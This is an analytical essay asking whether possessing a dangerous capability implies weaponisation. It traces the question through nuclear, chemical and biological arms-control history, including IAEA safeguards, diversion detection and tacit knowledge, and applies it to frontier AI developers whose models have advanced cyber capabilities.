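# Does Holding a Dangerous Capability Lead AI Developers to Weaponise It?

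## The argument from capability to weaponisation

Arms control often has to infer what an actor will build from what it could build. The usual argument is that an actor able to make a weapon is a danger whatever it says it plans to do, so other parties should control the ability itself. American officials and scientists applied this argument to atomic energy in 1946. It is now relevant to the companies that train the most capable AI models, because some of those models have abilities that an attacker would want.

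The clearest case so far is OpenAI's model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a single HTML file. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the model's release on 3 September. The company planned to open the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

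An official of a rival government might accept these results and know nothing else about OpenAI's plans. The limits on access apply only to customers, and OpenAI ran some of its own tests with the cyber protections off. Does the capability alone imply that OpenAI will turn Astra into a weapon? If not, should the official act as though it does?

A capability is what an actor could do with the people, knowledge, material and machines it already has. A country with a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, has a capability relevant to making bombs even if it only wants to recycle the fuel. Know-how is the knowledge that makes something work, including both written knowledge, such as reactor physics, and skill gained through practice. In AI, a dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could contribute to mass harm, such as expert-level hacking. A frontier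 developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains models at or near the most capable level in the world. It stores each model as a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with Astra's weights and enough chips can run Astra, so a thief who copied the weights would get the model without OpenAI's monitoring.

Latency means having the means to build a weapon without having built it. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan treats it as a matter of how quickly a government could produce a nuclear weapon if it decided to. Hedging means keeping latency on purpose, as an option for later. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at a philanthropic organisation, writes in the magazine Asterisk that two dozen countries do this. Weaponisation turns a capability into a means of attack or coercion that is ready for use, as when a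 government with a store of enriched uranium uses it to build a warhead and puts it on a missile. Intent is what an actor means to do with a capability, now or once circumstances change. The definition covers later circumstances because a government that sincerely wants only electricity today may want a bomb after losing a border war.

### The four premises

The argument has no agreed name, and no author seems to set it out in full. The version below is reconstructed from parts that different authors have stated.

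1. Whoever has the know-how can build the weapon.
2. The step from capability to weapon is short and easy to hide.
3. Those who can build the weapon tend to build it.
4. Outsiders can neither see intent nor rely on it, so capability must stand in for it.

Conclusion: outsiders should control and inspect capability itself.

The first two premises are about engineering, and the other two are about people and politics. If the first two hold, a state with the capability needs little more to build the weapon, and its neighbours would get little warning. Sagan complained that political scientists had often neglected the technical side of the nuclear fuel cycle, while the technical literature on latency had often neglected politics, so it is easy to get only half of the argument right.

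The list also leaves out the assumption that outsiders can observe and limit a capability more easily than they can judge intent. This is plausible for a uranium mine but less obvious for a file of model weights.

### Versions from the nuclear age

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their proposal, which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

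Something close to premise 1 appears on the report's second page. It notes that bombs need "the same industry and the same technology" that people everywhere use to raise their standard of living, and that competent scientists around the world already knew the principal findings. The same page notes wide scepticism about the opposing view, that no other country could match the mass of experience behind the American bomb. But the consultants did not think know-how was enough, and stressed that nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium. Acheson's committee estimated in its covering letter that the first round of disclosures would save at most a year for a nation that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself within five years.

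One passage combines premises 2 and 4. Work on atomic power and work on bombs are "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course, so if nations merely promise not to make bombs, each has only the others' "pledged word" to go on. Barnard and colleagues expected such promises to undermine themselves, because a nation that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme. This adds an important point to premise 3, which is that doubt about others' intent can create the temptation even in a nation that did not originally want the bomb.

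The consultants then drew the conclusion in an unusually strict form. They rejected a system in which nations ran their own atomic industries under inspection, citing one estimate that a single plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They proposed instead that an international agency own the dangerous steps outright, from the mines to the production of plutonium. A nation that mined its own uranium would then break the rules by the "mere fact" of mining, whatever its purpose, and other nations would not have to wait for evidence of a bomb.

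Even so, the consultants did not want to control everything. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, or making a weapon out of them. Medical tracers and small research reactors counted as safe. Power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which contains additives that spoil it for explosives, also counted as safe with some supervision. A nation that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. This conversion time, the time an actor needs to get from a permitted capability to a usable weapon, helped decide whether a power reactor counted as safe. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the technology changed.

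Others wanted to draw the line much further back. *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* (1980), an article in Foreign Affairs, observed that every fission technology uses and produces material that is, or could become, concentrated enough to explode. It concluded that no policy against the spread of nuclear weapons could work while countries remained committed to nuclear power.

The lasting phrase for premise 3 comes from a 1983 article by John Holdren in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that nuclear power programmes "may constitute an irresistible temptation" to produce nuclear weapons under provocation too weak to justify starting a weapons programme from nothing. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, quotes the phrase when setting out the conventional worry that it disputes. Holdren's claim is weaker than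 "irresistible temptation" sounds, because he wrote "may" and was describing a state under some provocation.

In a simple model, a government builds the bomb when the benefit it expects, *b*, is greater than the cost it expects, *c*. A nuclear power programme trains physicists and supplies reactors, which lowers the cost to *c′*. This changes the decision only for governments whose *b* lies between *c′* and *c*. A government that feels no threat still does not build, and one that fears for its survival would have built anyway. Holdren's claim is about the governments in between. The model does not imply that there are many of them, so their number has to be estimated from the historical record.

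Miller sorts the conventional worries into means, motive and political cover. Holdren's temptation belongs with the means, because it works through lower costs. The worries about motive are that the technology may create a demand for weapons where none existed, or that a nuclear bureaucracy may lobby for a weapons programme to enlarge its budget. Political cover supports premise 2, because a country that buys enrichment equipment for a power programme can plausibly deny that it wants a bomb. Holdren also argued that without the power programme, the same purchases would look unambiguously military.

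### A strong reading and a cautious one

People who accept the conclusion may be accepting either of two different claims. On the strong reading, capability makes weaponisation likely. This is a prediction, and it depends entirely on premise 3. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, came close to it in 1960 when he wrote that so far no country had "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it had the physical ability. Robichaud quotes him as an example of the pessimism of the time, and observes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

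On the cautious reading, outsiders must treat capability as if it led to weapons, because they cannot tell which holders will go on to build them and might find out too late. This can stand even if premise 3 is false. Let *p* be the probability that a particular holder weaponises, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of that risk that control would remove, and *k* the cost of control. Control is then worth its price when

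*p* × *r* × *L* > *k*.

If *L* is the destruction of a city, the product *pL* can be large even when *p* is small. A long record of restraint would refute Healey's generalisation, but in this argument it only lowers *p*.

Barnard and colleagues are mostly on the cautious side. They wanted as much atomic activity as possible to be of a kind whose safety was "no longer dependent on the motivation of the operators", which is a reason to control well-meaning nations too. This position only required them to believe that nobody could tell which nations would cheat, even if most would not.

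The cautious reading is harder to refute than the strong one, but this is partly a weakness. Without even rough estimates of *p* and *k*, it justifies controlling almost anything, since universities and chemical plants also hold capabilities that bear on weapons. It also depends heavily on premise 2. If conversion takes years and is visible from outside, watchers can wait until it begins before acting, which will usually be less burdensome than controlling everything upstream. Control may also raise *p*. Barnard and colleagues feared that half-measures would do this. They thought that a ban on putting reactor plutonium into bombs, backed only by national good faith and inspectors, would "stimulate and encourage surreptitious evasions". Their remedy was more control, but a reader could also take the point as a warning about treating every holder as a suspect.

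### From reactors to AI models

The question Astra raises also applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic credits the model with finding thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure, and first offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), left open whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

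By the time these models appeared, much writing on AI already borrowed from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so explicitly. Some study the first years of atomic energy and early attempts to control it. Others cover strategy between rival powers, international institutions, or domestic safety regulation. The reasoning from capability is clearest in the proposals to control what goes into a model. These proposals would govern advanced chips roughly as nuclear treaties govern plutonium and enriched uranium, and Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, explicitly revive the 1946 idea of international control.

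Critics reply that nuclear weapons and AI are too different for the comparison to help. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device that governments controlled, while AI has uses across the whole economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics misjudge the comparison's purpose. Many of the works she reviewed use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to open bold proposals to discussion, or to learn which policies would fail for AI, including some that worked for nuclear weapons. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

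The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy was workable on paper because every route to a bomb required uranium, which an agency could own at the mine. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. But Hatz, drawing on work by Sastry and colleagues, notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who obtains the weights does not have to repeat the training, so inspectors who monitored only the training of new models would miss that person.

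AI developers also differ from nuclear states. Premise 3 grew out of thinking about governments that feared their neighbours. A frontier developer has customers, investors and a home government, but no border to defend, so any temptation to weaponise must take another form. Robichaud, writing in 2023, saw a further difference, which bears on the argument's conclusion. Nuclear inspectors know which activities they are looking for, but at the time there was no consensus on which AI activities were unsafe. He also did not think that separating military from peaceful uses was the main difficulty, since safety researchers worried just as much about powerful civilian systems whose goals had gone wrong.

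## What arms control treaties assume about capability and purpose

Arms control agreements reflect different parts of the argument from capability. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, most countries may enrich uranium, separate plutonium and run reactors as long as they do not build a bomb. Governments that refuse to sell enrichment equipment, or that press another country to give up enrichment, want to stop the capability itself from spreading. Under the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, whether a substance is allowed depends mainly on why someone holds it. These choices determine what an inspector has to look for.

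### Permission and denial

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the US, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear explosives, and Article III obliges these members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify this. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Some military uses are also lawful. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a country may withdraw uranium from ordinary inspection to fuel a naval reactor, if it makes an arrangement with the agency and does not use the material for explosives in the meantime.

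This differs greatly from the 1946 plan, under which a nation would have broken the rules just by mining uranium. The NPT's drafters kept part of premise 4 because they did not want to rely on promises alone. But they also assumed that inspectors could tell peaceful work from a weapons programme, and could do so in time.

Governments tried withholding nuclear technology before they turned to inspections. *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983) recounts that the US, the Soviet Union and Britain at first made it a crime to pass on the technology. By the early 1950s all three had the bomb and France seemed likely to follow, so in 1954 the US authorised nuclear exports under inspection. A year later the four countries declassified most nuclear technology but kept enrichment secret. By 1983 at least ten countries had enrichment technology, and the IAEA thought that 20 to 25 could reprocess spent fuel.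 It concluded that embargoes had slowed the spread but would steadily lose their effect, and might push some countries to build fuel cycles outside inspection. The agency had an interest in this conclusion, since its main statutory objective is to promote nuclear energy, but its figures suggest that secrecy did little more than delay the spread.

Export controls remain in a narrower form. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, lists nuclear materials and plants that should go only to buyers under IAEA safeguards. A second list covers dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive. Some governments go further. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the US, and American officials have at times demanded that Iran give up all enrichment.

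The best argument for denial is that an inspected plant still gives its owner a capability. In a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, safeguards specialist John Carlson discusses the secret, nearly finished Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. One concern at the time was that, if Israel had reported the reactor to the IAEA instead, Syria might have run it under inspection while building the means to break out later. The NPT also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A government that believes premise 2, and expects its neighbour's intent to change, will not find inspection sufficient, however well it is done.

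### How IAEA safeguards work

A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of members without nuclear weapons, must first declare all its nuclear material. It also fills in a questionnaire for each facility, describing the layout and the form, quantity, location and flow of the material inside. Inspectors visit to check that the facility matches the description, and can repeat the check until the facility has been decommissioned.

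The next step is accounting, which works much like a bank audit. The operator divides its site into areas and records what enters and leaves each one. At the end of a period, usually about a year, it takes stock, and the inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count the items, and weigh and sample some of them. This is fairly easy at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel comes in assemblies that they can count. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes in solution and some of it sticks to the equipment.

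The physicist Thomas Cochran wrote in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) that the resulting error, called the inventory difference, is typically 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through the plant. Spent fuel from a common type of power reactor is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes a year handles some 800 kg of plutonium and cannot account for 4 to 8 kg of it. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. A commercial plant may be ten times larger, and Cochran estimated that its owner could divert a bomb's worth in about a month without detection.

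Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over a spent-fuel pond records anyone who moves the fuel. They are needed because an operator could hide a theft by replacing stolen fuel assemblies with dummies, or by borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave. By the end of 2013, the IAEA was receiving data remotely from 278 surveillance and radiation systems at 123 facilities, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

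Finally, inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces and sending the dust to a laboratory, which can measure the enrichment of individual uranium particles. Enrichment plants almost always release a few particles, so an operator that claims to make only reactor fuel will find it hard to hide a run of bomb-grade uranium. Cochran quotes another physicist, Marvin Miller, who thought this method had dramatically improved confidence after its introduction in 1995. But Miller also said that samples would not reveal whether an operator had made more low-enriched uranium than it declared, and that a small hidden plant could then finish enriching the surplus.

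### How quickly inspectors must find a diversion

The agency bases its targets on estimates of how much material a country needs and how long it would take to turn that material into bomb parts. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (HEU), 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. HEU is uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because it would need further enrichment. The IAEA warns against confusing these figures with critical masses, since they also allow for losses during manufacture.

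The agency's conversion time is slightly narrower than the general idea introduced earlier, because it covers turning the material into finished metal components but not moving it to the workshop or assembling the device. The 2022 glossary gives the same estimates as the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which also lists the agency's timeliness goals, its targets for how soon it should detect a sudden diversion.

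| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency may relax these goals in countries where it has concluded that nothing is hidden.

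The purpose of all this is to give a warning that other governments can use. A working paper from NPPP (2014), a University of Texas project on preventing proliferation, describes the aim as timely warning, so that the world can stop the country from turning the missing material into weapons. Let *D* be the longest time between a diversion and its discovery, *R* the time other governments need to respond, and *C* the conversion time. The warning is useful only if

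*D* + *R* < *C*.

The IAEA's own standard is weaker than this. Under its 2001 glossary, detection time need only correspond approximately to conversion time, which leaves no time for *R*.

Suppose a country removes two fuel assemblies, holding about 10 kg of plutonium, from a reactor's storage pond the day after the inspectors leave, and puts dummies in their place. Suppose also that conversion takes 60 days, near the middle of the IAEA's range for irradiated fuel, and that other governments need 30 days to agree on pressure and apply it. If the inspectors return after three months, *D* + *R* is 90 + 30 = 120 days, twice as long as the country needs. It would have finished the weapon components a month before anyone noticed the dummies. To satisfy the rule, the inspectors must discover the theft in under 30 days. A camera that sends pictures to the IAEA in Vienna could cut *D* to perhaps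 two days, bringing the total to 32 days, well within the 60 needed for conversion.

The same scheme would not work for plutonium metal, however good the cameras were. The conversion time is at most ten days, so a 30-day response would be too slow even if the alarm sounded at the moment of the theft.

Cochran thought the estimated conversion time of seven to ten days was realistic. He calculated that Los Alamos needed nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb. The one-month goal therefore puzzled him, because it was longer than the conversion time but still too short for diplomacy to work. Slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a course critical of current practice, state that timely detection is impossible for these metals. Carlson is far more sympathetic to the IAEA, but he too writes in his Belfer Center paper that timely detection will always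 be very difficult, "if not impossible", for separated plutonium and centrifuge enrichment.

Centrifuges are a problem because of how much they can produce. Goldston, Walker and Glaser modelled a commercial enrichment plant whose owner reconfigures one unit with an eighth of the total capacity. That unit could then make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month if it also used ten days' worth of earlier output as feed. They argue that instruments left running in the plant could detect the change quickly. That would shorten *D* but not *R*, and some evidence suggests that *R* can be very long. According to Carlson, the IAEA's Board took over three years to declare Iran in breach after the main evidence emerged. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, from the American non-proliferation think tank NPEC, adds that accounting discrepancies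 at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe have remained unresolved for years or even decades.

Cochran also thought the thresholds for plutonium and HEU were too high. He and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted to cut them by a factor of about eight. They estimated that a country with little technical skill could get a one-kiloton explosion from 3 kg of plutonium. If they are right, an accounting error equal to half the plutonium threshold may conceal enough material for a whole bomb.

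The IAEA's conversion times, however, assume that a country already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Few countries would be this well prepared. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that Cochran cites estimated that a country without a reprocessing plant would need four to six months to build a crude one. Premise 2 is therefore partly an assumption of the system rather than a finding about any particular country. The assumption is sensible for an inspector who does not know what is hidden, but the table does not prove that the step to a weapon usually takes weeks.

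These points suggest that permission works for some capabilities but not others. Inspectors can give enough warning at a tolerable cost for ordinary reactor fuel, but probably not for stocks of separated plutonium or HEU, so even someone who rejects premise 3 has a reason to want fewer such stocks. Roberts notes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the timeliness goals also require work at hundreds of very low-risk facilities, and that the agency cannot afford to meet them everywhere.

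### Diversion instead of intent

Inspectors can conclude that a government has diverted nuclear material without deciding whether it wants a bomb. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the last phrase spares the IAEA an unrealistic standard of proof. Inspectors are more likely to discover that material is missing, and that the government cannot account for it, than to find a warhead.

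The phrase does not make every accounting gap a violation. On Carlson's reading, the IAEA's Board must have enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. But the agreements also let the Board report a country when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Board can therefore report a government that refuses to cooperate, even if nobody can prove what it did. Carlson counts six countries that the IAEA has reported for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

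The Board still considers purpose, because it may infer an intended use from the facts, but it avoids trying to guess what a government is privately thinking. Inspectors can therefore apply the same test to Japan and Libya without announcing that they trust one and suspect the other, and a country with nothing to hide can pass it by keeping good records.

The limits of the test are clearest in India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's conclusion that the items it inspected in these countries "remained in peaceful activities". Their agreements cover only specified material and plants, so the conclusion is not a mistake, but a reader who took it as a verdict on the countries' intentions would be badly misled.

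### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Until 1991 inspectors in NPT countries had a similar problem in practice. The countries' agreements covered all nuclear material, but inspectors mostly checked the material and sites that governments had declared. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA discussed Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear research centre. It described Iraq as abiding by its obligations and thought the planned inspections would have been "more than adequate" to detect diversion there.

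After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered an extensive secret programme to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency had expected any such programme to have links to declared facilities that would reveal it. As Carlson recounts in the Belfer Center paper, Iraq's had no obvious links. Inspectors could therefore have accounted for all the nuclear material at the declared sites without discovering the programme.

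Laura Rockwood, who spent 28 years in the IAEA's legal office, describes the response in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, published by the Arms Control Association. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's member states affirmed that inspectors must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to adopt. Under the protocol a government also reports on uranium mines, research related to the fuel cycle, and exports of certain equipment and materials, such as the very pure graphite that some reactors use. Inspectors get access to more places, often at short notice. According to an IAEA factsheet, 136 countries had the protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

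The information is useful because separate activities can look innocent on their own. A conversion plant handles uranium, and a research reactor makes medical isotopes. The IAEA's 2014 report describes how a country could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a hidden workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor and separate the plutonium somewhere else. A facility-by-facility check would miss half of this route, because only two of the four steps involve a declared site. Analysts in Vienna map such routes for each country and set a goal for detecting each step, a process they call acquisition path analysis.

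The state-level concept, a term the agency first used in its report for 2004, extends this way of thinking. Inspectors consider a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole and design a plan for that country. They consider six factors, including the type of agreement, the country's fuel cycle and technical skills, and how well it cooperates. If they conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, they can reduce routine work. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that burns low-enriched uranium. Once inspectors are satisfied that the country has no hidden reprocessing, they can visit once a year instead of four times, because the spent fuel is of little use for a bomb without a plant to extract the plutonium.

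So capability returned to the system after 1991, but with a different role than in 1946. The agency uses it to decide where to look and how often. Having an enrichment plant still doesn't break any rule, and the path analysis explicitly excludes any judgement about whether a government intends to follow a path.

### The objections to the state-level concept

Russia openly challenged the concept at the IAEA's General Conference in 2012, and other countries shared some of its concerns. Rockwood found Russia's challenge surprising, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement of its own. The critics feared that the agency would make political and subjective judgements about countries. They wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "safeguards-relevant information", and asked what authority the agency's staff had to proceed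 without member states' approval. Carlson also reports concern about protection against false or forged information.

The IAEA replied in 2014, after six technical meetings with member states. It said that the concept created no new rights or obligations, that the list of six factors was exhaustive, and that staff would assess all of them objectively. The great majority of its information would still come from governments and its own inspections. On forgery, Carlson argues in the Belfer Center paper that a tip does not replace an inspection. If someone claims that a particular building houses centrifuges, inspectors can go and look, and an innocent government benefits from letting them in.

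A more radical objection was that inspectors had no right to look for undeclared material unless a country had adopted the Additional Protocol. Under a milder version, they could follow up signs of hidden work but not search for them. Rockwood rejects both, because the standard agreement of the early 1970s gives the agency a right and an obligation to ensure safeguards on "all" nuclear material, and its drafters turned down a proposal to limit inspectors to what a government reported. The protocol gave inspectors better tools for a duty they already had. She also points out that the milder version is absurd, since inspectors are unlikely to find signs of hidden work without looking for them.

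Rockwood defends a system that she helped to build, but her legal argument is strong. The worry about subjectivity is harder to dismiss. Carlson, who supports the reforms, acknowledges that safeguards conclusions are becoming more qualitative and more dependent on expert judgement. A country's cooperation, for instance, is harder to measure than its plutonium. Two countries that made the same promise may now receive different levels of inspection, and the one inspected less may be the one that has been easier to work with. This seems acceptable after Iraq, because the old uniform system overlooked the same things in every country.

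### Judging a substance by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, had to deal with materials far more common than plutonium. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it can be converted into mustard gas in one step. They use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics. Banning these substances would shut down much of the chemical industry, but if the treaty banned only a fixed list of weapons, chemists could get around it by inventing new ones.

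The Chemical Weapons Convention uses what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, which bans substances based on the purpose they are held for rather than what they are. Article II counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The ban therefore covers a new nerve agent as soon as someone invents it. Novichok agents were already illegal as weapons when an attacker used one in Salisbury in 2018, although member states did not add them to the convention's lists until the following year.

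The clause on types and quantities partly solves the problem that this rule seems to make legality depend on intent, which premise 4 warns against. Inspectors cannot observe what a factory manager intends to do with thiodiglycol, but they can compare the amount in the tanks with the amount of ink the factory sells. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, uses lists of chemicals to decide what companies must declare and where its inspectors go. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on these lists. For the most dangerous group of listed chemicals, which has few peaceful uses, the convention adds a limit of one tonne per country.

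Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits members from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A hospital may lawfully hold botulinum toxin, for example, because doctors inject tiny doses to treat muscle spasms, but a government with kilograms of it would struggle to name a medical use. The word "justification" also puts some of the burden on the holder, so others can object even if it hasn't admitted to a hostile plan.

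The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. When diplomats negotiated it, between 1969 and 1971, the US had just renounced biological weapons, and many officials thought the weapons had limited military value. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspection on its territory, and Western governments doubted that inspection would work anyway. Under Article VI, a member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. After joining, the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme.

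The doubts about inspection had a technical basis. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium is scarce, hard to make and measurable by the gram. Microbes reproduce, so someone who takes a single vial from a laboratory can grow a large stock, and an inspector may still find the original tube full. An equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium would therefore mean little. A fermenter that makes a vaccine can later make a weapon, and a careful crew could clean it in between.

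From 1995 to 2001, members nevertheless negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The US rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and that visits could expose companies' trade secrets and US biological defence work. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would have made cheating riskier. The convention still relies on a small support office in Geneva and on yearly reports that no international inspector checks.

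## Whether know-how is enough to build the weapon

Premise 1 is that whoever has the know-how can build the weapon. The consultants of 1946 qualified this by pointing out that nobody could build an atomic bomb without uranium. Later scholars questioned whether a group that gets hold of the documents has the know-how at all.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that someone can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can. Most cyclists, for example, could not say exactly how they stay upright, and children learn to ride by practising.

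### Copying the first atomic bombs

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. If all the designers retired without training successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it, even with the old documents.

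*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the two scholars' evidence for newspaper readers. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the US was about to test. The Soviet designers who tried simply to copy it were among the most sophisticated physicists in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, the British effort took longer than the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, and produced a significantly different design.

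These delays had other causes besides a lack of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, and even a perfect copy of the design would have been useless without it. The British case is more informative in one respect, because Britain had experienced people as well as documents. It suggests that a few experienced people cannot replace a whole organisation that has done the work before.

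The Los Alamos laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Eugene Wigner, a physicist, had advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Decades later, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that using them still required human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country counted as fully experienced designers.

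By contrast, an experiment at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggests that the physics was within reach of outsiders long ago. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapon design and asked them to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. When they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and an intermediary passed it to experienced bomb designers, who worked out what would have happened. Because the three worked on paper, they never had to machine plutonium or find out why a real component had failed, work that involves much of the tacit knowledge.

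MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that their findings don't rule out people who take short cuts assembling a crude device fairly quickly, and they think South Africa's programme did this to some extent. So the evidence against premise 1 is strongest for an efficient, reliable weapon. A government that would accept a heavy, wasteful weapon needs less skill, provided it has the uranium or plutonium.

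### Why biological weapons programmes took so long

Microbes reproduce, so a shortage of material cannot explain why biological weapons programmes have struggled. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, examined past programmes and found that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success. Results also depended on how managers organised the work and whether colleagues could learn from one another. She found the same constraints in South Africa's programme and that of the terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made them worse, because people in a covert programme cannot share knowledge freely.

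In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave two examples of how long scientists took to learn bioweapons work. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new facility called Vector with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. The virologists needed about five years to learn the skills specific to weapons, even though weapons scientists from another Soviet facility trained them. The American programme had nobody to learn from, and its former scientists told her they took about two decades to feel they knew enough about the agents to use them as weapons.

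Part of her explanation is that living things are sensitive to humidity, the acidity of the water and small differences in handling. Experienced biologists can tell when cells look healthy but often cannot explain how. The skill also transfers poorly between agents. Experience with anthrax is little help with plague, so a group that fails with one agent and switches to another may have to start again.

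She also noticed that veterans of these programmes tended to underestimate the difficulty. When she asked one Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he replied that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. One would expect this if much of his knowledge was tacit, since people easily overlook skills they have never had to explain.

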